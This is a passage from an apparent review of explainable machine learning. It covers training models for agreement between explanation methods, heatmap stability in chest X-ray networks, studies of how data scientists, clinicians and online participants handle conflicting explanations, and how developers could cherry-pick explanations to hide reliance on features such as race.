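Schwarzschild and colleagues write that accuracy stays well above that of a linear model even for high values of $\lambda$. On California Housing, however, the lead shrank to less than one percentage point. When they used only the Pearson term there, with $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent, below that of logistic regression, so a developer would do better to use the simpler model.

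Agreement can rise while both explanations stay wrong. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether PEAR makes explanations uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and measured the share of explanations with at least one random feature in the top five. For LIME on Electricity, the share fell from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent with PEAR. Across six explanation methods and three datasets, it fell in twelve cases, rose in five and stayed the same in one. All five increases were on California Housing, where the share for SHAP more than doubled, from 8.7 to 20.4 per cent.

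So PEAR did not generally fill explanations with noise. But the test cannot detect when two methods agree on the wrong order of the useful features. Training for agreement also makes agreement weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because PEAR rewards agreement whether they are right or wrong.

The other objection is that training changes the model being explained. The networks' outputs became closer to linear as $\lambda$ increased, so PEAR changes the function the networks compute as well as their explanations. This can help a developer who deploys the new network, since a simpler function may be easier to explain. But the new network's explanations do not show how the original network made its predictions.

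Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made the networks more linear but hardly improved agreement, so linearity alone did not produce the gain. Explanation methods can disagree even when the model is exactly linear. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1) and ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient times input is (3, 10) and ranks $x_2$ first.

Schwarzschild and colleagues regard consensus as a sanity check that makes the choice of explanation method matter less. They do not claim that consensus alone makes a model more interpretable, and they leave open whether people would judge PEAR models better.

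### Training attention towards attributions

The same idea could bring attention closer to a post-hoc explanation by adding a training penalty for the distance between the attention weights and a set of scaled attributions. But the attributions change as the attention weights change, so training would have to recompute them repeatedly. Suppose the three-word classifier's attention weights moved to the scaled Shapley values, (0.15, 0.61, 0.24), and the word scores stayed the same. The output would change from −0.5 to −0.98, and the scaled Shapley values would change to about (0.02, 0.68, 0.29).

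If the word scores can also change during training, the model may match the target without changing its predictions much. Wiegreffe and Pinter did the reverse in *Attention is not not Explanation* by training attention away from its original weights. They varied the strength of this pressure and plotted the change in attention against the change in predictions. If attention can change a lot while predictions barely change, it is easy to manipulate. In such a model, a match between attention and SHAP after training would only show that the penalty had worked.

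Other methods try to make attention more faithful without training it to match another attribution. Chrysostomou and Aletras, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), scale the word representations with information about the task before they enter the attention mechanism. According to the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), Bai and colleagues train only the attention layers, using random masks and keeping the later layers fixed, to direct attention towards words that are truly associated with the predicted label. These methods could also bring attention closer to SHAP, but their value would have to be judged by faithfulness tests rather than by that agreement.

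### Choosing a network with stable explanations

In a position paper from July 2026, Elangovan and Ting recommend considering explanations when choosing a network. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. After eight rounds of training, in which only the new final layers changed, they saved each network's heatmaps. They then trained more of the layers and made new heatmaps after round 19. Stability is the intersection over union of the early and late heatmaps for the same image, made with the same method. They calculated it on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages:

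| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Relative change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | −1.3% | 93.6% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | −17.3% | 97.3% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | −26.2% | 97.3% |

LayerCAM is a class activation map that weights every position by its own gradient. InceptionV3 was the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was when measured with Grad-CAM++. This supports the paper's central claim that a stability result holds only for the method used to measure it.

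The 1.3 per cent for DenseNet201 compares two stability scores and does not measure how far the LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps overlap. Suppose that at both stages LayerCAM highlighted the left lung and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the right. Each method would have a stability of 1, and the change between methods would be zero, although the two methods disagreed completely. Elangovan and Ting also propose that benchmarks penalise networks whose stability varies between methods. By that measure alone, a network with a score of 0.38 under both methods would look better than InceptionV3.

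Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 for uses where explanations are critical, arguing that all three networks predict equally well. All three have an AUC above 0.99, but DenseNet201 misclassified 6.4 per cent of test images, while the other two misclassified 2.7 per cent. The evidence also comes from only three networks and one task. They hypothesise that DenseNet201's dense connections between layers account for its stability.

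Stability during training is not always desirable either. If a network stops relying on an artefact and starts using signs of disease, a faithful heatmap should change. Elangovan and Ting accept that their measures assess consistency, not clinical correctness, and suggest adding radiologists' annotations. They also accept that different heatmap methods measure different things, and see this as a reason to report several methods instead of merging them. They argue that if one method makes a network look stable and another makes it look unstable, a hospital cannot tell from a combined score which conclusion to act on.

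## How people handle conflicting explanations

If a developer neither merges two conflicting explanations nor changes the model, someone has to decide how to interpret them. That person may be a data scientist who knows how the tools work, or a doctor who sees only their output. None of the studies below showed people attention weights next to a post-hoc explanation, so they offer only indirect evidence about how people handle hybrid explanations.

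### What data scientists count as a conflict

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between methods. The interviewees came from mailing lists on explainable machine learning and used such tools in their daily work, so the figures probably overstate how often other data scientists notice a conflict.

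The interviewees looked for different kinds of conflict. Twenty-one cared most about which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen also compared signs, 18 compared the order of the top features, and 16 checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. These answers led to the six metrics described earlier.

One interviewee described a refused loan where one explanation showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal. The interviewee would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The model and prediction were the same in both cases, so someone who ran only one explanation tool would have trusted or rejected the model depending on which tool they used.

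### How they choose between methods

The separate user study also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews, so the two studies reached 38 people in total, although the paper's introduction calls the user study participants "another set".

Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Bar charts showed the scores of all seven features. Krishna and colleagues chose pairs that disagreed strongly according to their metrics, and told participants to assume that the prediction of high risk was correct. Yet in 32 per cent of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely agreed, so people do not always see a conflict when the metrics show strong disagreement.

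Participants who saw at least some disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, with "it depends" as a third option. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0 per cent. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has a better theory, is newer or is more stable | 33% |
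| The explanation matches intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tables | 23% |

The first and last reasons, together 56 per cent, concern the method's reputation, so participants who relied on them would make the same choice whatever the two charts showed. Those who chose the explanation that matched their intuition were judging whether it was plausible. None of the three reasons tests whether the explanation describes the model, though the survey gave participants little besides charts to go on.

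People who choose explanations by intuition may also discard a warning of bias. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. Someone else might reject that chart because it doesn't seem sensible, but an auditor would need to see it if the model does rely on race.

Participants also described their everyday work. Twenty had used explanation methods before, and 14 of the 19 who answered had encountered disagreements. Seven of those 14 relied on rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way of deciding, and two would use a measure such as fidelity (also called faithfulness). The paper reports that 86 per cent of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure, but this is 12 of the 14 who had encountered disagreements. Those 12 make up 48 per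 cent of all 25 participants.

### Intensive-care staff and correct alerts

Clinicians can examine the patient, which data scientists usually can't do. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia. Eleven had used computer-based decision support, but none of it was driven by AI.

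The interviews included two scenarios with a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each alert, the screen listed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. In the first scenario, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other method did not list it. In the second, both methods listed the vital sign but ranked it differently. The alert was correct in both scenarios.

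The clinicians were not much concerned by the discrepancies, as long as the alert was accurate. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision, and six said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would then go to the bedside and work out what was wrong with the patient.

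The clinicians did care about what the explanations contained, though. Twelve said that agreement with their own reasoning builds trust, and a neonatal specialist preferred one method because it fitted their existing beliefs. Three warned that ambiguous factors may cause confusion. One of the three, a senior doctor, had also said that disagreement between explanations was not a problem, but thought that a factor out of context could be enough to make them less certain.

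The study does not show how clinicians handle conflicting explanations when an alert is wrong, because it contained no false alerts and measured opinions rather than decisions. In either scenario, a clinician who ignored the conflict or believed the more plausible list would still have reached the right conclusion about the patient. With a false alert, doing the same could lead them to accept a convincing explanation for something that isn't happening. The conflict might also make them look again and discover the error.

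The condition "provided the alert is accurate" is also hard to apply in practice. When an alert appears, clinicians can know how often the system has been right before, but not yet whether this patient will deteriorate. Rahman and colleagues call for studies in which the system's predictions are plausible but conflict with what clinicians expect.

### Heatmaps and text for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. The participants were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a short generated text and 20 with both.

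Across all images, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and heatmap together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the heatmap alone. Participants also liked the text best. They judged the model with heatmaps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although the predictions came from the same classifier.

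Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Explanations with more of it helped participants when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. An explanation can describe real features of an X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis, making that diagnosis more convincing. When the AI was wrong and the text was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than without any explanation. A less accurate explanation of a wrong diagnosis could help them notice the error.

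The study supports showing a heatmap next to generated text, but it provides little evidence about conflicts between attribution methods. Kayser and colleagues used only one such method, Grad-CAM, and did not vary whether the heatmap and the text agreed. Their ratings also measure clinical correctness, not faithfulness. The study's warning about plausibility still applies to such conflicts. A doctor who settles a conflict between SHAP and Grad-CAM by choosing the more medically sensible map may be more easily misled when the prediction is wrong.

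### Conflicting explanations of misinformation

The most direct experiment on conflict comes from outside medicine. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people online to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The language model GPT-4o wrote two kinds of explanation, one about the language of the claim and the other about the speaker and the context. Each explanation indicated whether the claim was true or false, but participants did not see an overall verdict from the AI.

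| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Usefulness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | not asked |
| Language only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Speaker and context only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between seeing conflicting explanations and seeing no explanation, but they rated the conflicting pair as more useful than either explanation alone. Asking users whether they like seeing both explanations is therefore a poor test of whether it helps them.

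A second experiment, with 231 people, added political claims and showed the two explanations one after the other. For political claims, accuracy was 70 to 78 per cent when the second explanation agreed with the first and 22 to 29 per cent when it conflicted. People who saw no explanation scored 56 per cent, although Gong and colleagues left this group out of their statistical tests. People guessing out of confusion would be right about half the time, so something in the claims or the explanations must have led people towards the wrong answer. When two explanations conflict on a true-or-false claim, one of them must support the wrong answer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of conflict from the effect of bad advice.

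Participants in the second experiment also described how they decided. Some used the conflict to confirm what they already believed, while others compared the arguments and changed their minds. A few were left uncertain, including one who said reading both explanations had lowered their confidence.

The two texts disagreed about whether a claim was true, but attribution methods such as attention and SHAP usually disagree about what produced the same prediction. A user could therefore accept both explanations and still accept the prediction. The closest parallel is a conflict of signs, where one tool presents a feature as evidence for the label and the other as evidence against it. Even there, doctors reading heatmaps may react differently from the online workers who read the short texts.

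### Choosing the explanation that looks best

A developer can also run several methods and show users only the most convenient result. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) distinguish strategies that tamper with the model or its data from strategies that work at the explanation stage. For the first kind, a developer could train a model to behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates. The second kind is easier, because the developer only has to choose the method, its settings or the result to show.

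The earlier lending example, in which an occupation code always matches the applicant's sex, shows how easy this is. A lender accused of discrimination could publish the marginal SHAP value for sex, which is zero, and omit the conditional one. The published number is correct, and an auditor could reproduce it. But the customer would not learn that the occupation code separates men from women just as well as a column for sex would.

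The more methods a developer tries, the easier it becomes to find a convenient one. Suppose a model relies on race, and each of seven methods has a 30 per cent chance of leaving race out of its top three features for a given applicant. If the methods erred independently, the chance that at least one of them leaves it out would be

$$1 - 0.7^7 \approx 0.92.$$

Real methods share some of their errors, so the true figure would be lower. If the developer had to name the method before seeing any results, the figure would return to 30 per cent. Fixing and recording the method and its settings in advance therefore removes much of the opportunity to choose a method that hides the feature, unless the developer already knows which one tends to hide it.

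Goethals and colleagues analyze what a provider could do and why, but they don't measure how often it happens. The user study by Krishna and colleagues suggests that people can select explanations without bad intent. A data scientist who keeps the explanation that matches intuition and discards the other may sincerely want to inform the customer, but the model will still look more sensible to the customer than it is. The X-ray results indicate that always showing the most convincing explanation could harm users by hiding the odd-looking ones that could have helped them spot a wrong prediction.

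### Showing the disagreement as a warning

The obvious remedy is to show users the conflict. Rahman and colleagues argue that discrepancies encouraged clinicians to examine the output critically instead of accepting it passively, but their evidence comes from interviews about correct alerts. Some participants in the misinformation study also described this kind of scrutiny, but it did not make the group as a whole more accurate.

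A conflict is a useful warning about a prediction only if it occurs more often when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a hospital system issues 100 alerts, of which 80 are correct and 20 are false:

| | Conflicts among 80 correct alerts | Conflicts among 20 false alerts | Share of conflicts that are false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict equally common in both | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Conflict twice as common in false alerts | 32 | 16 | 33% |

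In the first row, the doctor learns nothing new from a conflict, since 20 per cent of all alerts are false anyway. This could easily happen when two methods differ because of their baselines or their treatment of interactions, since these differences can produce conflicts for correct and incorrect predictions alike. A warning would then take up time and perhaps make doctors doubt correct alerts. In the second row, the conflict is a reason to check the patient more carefully, although two thirds of the flagged alerts are still correct.

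A developer can find out which row applies by counting conflicts in past cases with known outcomes, before showing any warning to doctors. Testing whether doctors would then use the warning well would take an experiment like that of Kayser and colleagues, with correct and incorrect predictions, in which some participants see two conflicting attribution maps and others see only one.

Disclosure is also useful to auditors, regardless of these rates. An auditor who receives the settings and results of every method the developer ran can check whether the published explanation was the only one that left out race. Unlike a nurse responding to an alert, the auditor has time to trace the cause of a conflict and can query the model.
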